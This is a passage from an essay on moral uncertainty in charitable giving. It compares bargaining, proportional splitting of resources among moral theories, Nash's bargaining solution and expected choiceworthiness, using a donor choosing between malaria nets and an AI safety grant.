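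In one of their cases, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism mildly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality mildly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. If Jenny considers both decisions together, the bargain is to let the two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, so each theory prevails on the decision where its preference is stronger. If she considers them separately, there is nothing to trade, and each is settled by a coin flip.

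Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry that the choice between these two ways of viewing the problem is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, so she should take the bargain, but she doesn't have to bargain over her whole lifetime, because nobody can plan that far in advance.

It is unclear whether bargaining is better than adding up expected scores, an approach known as maximising expected choiceworthiness. In an early draft of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred the latter. The published version leaves the question open, because maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to have many of the same advantages as bargaining if theories are first rescaled, much as in variance normalisation.

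### Splitting the money

Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts from the idea that a person should divide her resources among theories in proportion to her credences and use each share as its theory recommends. Someone who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours the long-term future would split her donations 60/40 between the two causes. The donor in this report's example would spend 800,000 dollars on nets and 200,000 on the AI grant. At the assumed rates, the nets would save 160 lives and the grant 20 in expectation, counting only people alive now.

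Splitting money between moral theories can go badly wrong when the theories oppose each other. In a case from Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, Jane is evenly divided between a theory that favours more happy people being born and one that favours fewer births. If she gives half her savings to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets are also good according to both theories, though less good than the charity each ranks first, so she should spend all the money on nets. They therefore treat the proportional split as the fallback if there is no deal, and use Nash's bargaining solution to find a better outcome where one exists.

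The donor can gain from this only if she has a third option. Suppose, to use invented figures, that spending a million dollars on disease surveillance scored 500,000 on the long-term view, 190 on the other consequentialism and 900 on contractualism. The proportional split scores about 200,000, 180 and 800, so surveillance is better on every view. Under Nash's solution, she spends about 933,000 dollars on surveillance and 67,000 on nets.

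Proportional splitting doesn't apply when a choice can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest holding a lottery among the theories in such cases, or choosing the option most likely to win it. They disagree among themselves about whether letting a lottery decide is plausible.

Another worry about a proportional split is that other people also give to these causes. If the donor thinks a fifth of the total funding for both should go to AI safety, and it already receives more than that, she should give her whole million to nets. If it receives much less, she should give it all to AI safety. Splitting her own money proportionally makes more sense if she cares about acting on each view she finds plausible than if she cares about the overall result.

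Some large funders already divide their money in roughly this way. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, calls its approach worldview diversification. As Kaczmarek and colleagues describe it, the organisation spreads its credence over several "worldviews", which combine moral and factual beliefs, and gives each some resources. They find its stated reasons somewhat imprecise. Its grants fit the description, since it was the main funder of the nets for the Congo and has also paid for research on AI safety. But a funder with billions of dollars would spread its money even if it had no moral doubts, because the best opportunities in any one field run out. A donor with a million dollars is much less likely to exhaust them.

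Bob Fischer concludes that anyone with some credence in contractualism probably shouldn't want all resources to go to extinction risk. This conclusion also depends on the method. It is true for a donor who splits her money, but a donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness with the scores in the table should give everything to the AI grant, even with 0.5 credence in contractualism.

Donors can use Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* to see how their own answer changes. The user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, including moral theories and attitudes to risk, and the delegates divide a budget among charitable projects. Rethink Priorities has also used the tool to allocate money among global health charities that GiveWell has evaluated, and to see what changes if animals count. But in its funding request, *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*,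 the group admits that the test version may be too complex for advising donors, because some users don't know the moral theories and others can't say how much credence they give them. It proposed adding a short quiz. This could help a donor state her credences, but she would still have to choose a method for combining them.

### Whether large stakes should decide

Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can object that a vote of 0.8 to 0.2 leaves out the million lives at stake on the long-term view. Nets would win by the same margin if the other two views preferred them only slightly, say by 101 to 100. Deciding this way seems reckless, like harming many people on a 51% credence.

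The objection is right when theories share a unit. Suppose the donor rejected contractualism and gave 0.4 credence to the long-term view and 0.6 to the other consequentialist view. The AI grant would then score 400,060 and the nets 200. Both theories count lives, so she couldn't dismiss the result by calling them incomparable.

But she could question the score of 1,000,000. It rests on guesses about the grant's effect and the size of future generations, and it would fall to zero if the grant were as likely to backfire as to help. These are doubts about facts, so she should correct the score before applying any of the methods. Only strong doubts would change the result, because without contractualism an expected score above about 350 would be enough for the AI grant to win.

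The objection is much weaker when the choice is between consequentialism and contractualism. The long-term view's million and contractualism's 1,000 are no more comparable than 30 degrees and 20 kilograms, because they are not measured in the same units. A contractualist could just as well say that it is a very grave wrong for a donor to let children die whom they could have saved.

Bargaining lets large stakes count without a common unit, because each theory gives way on what matters least to it. Suppose a donor is evenly divided between the long-term view and a strict constraint against working for AI companies, and one of those companies has offered her a job. If the long-term view gives priority to the money and the constraint matters mainly for the job, she should refuse the job and give the million dollars to AI safety. But if the donor in the example is deciding only between nets and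 the AI grant, she has nothing to trade, and the long-term view gets at most its 200,000 dollars.
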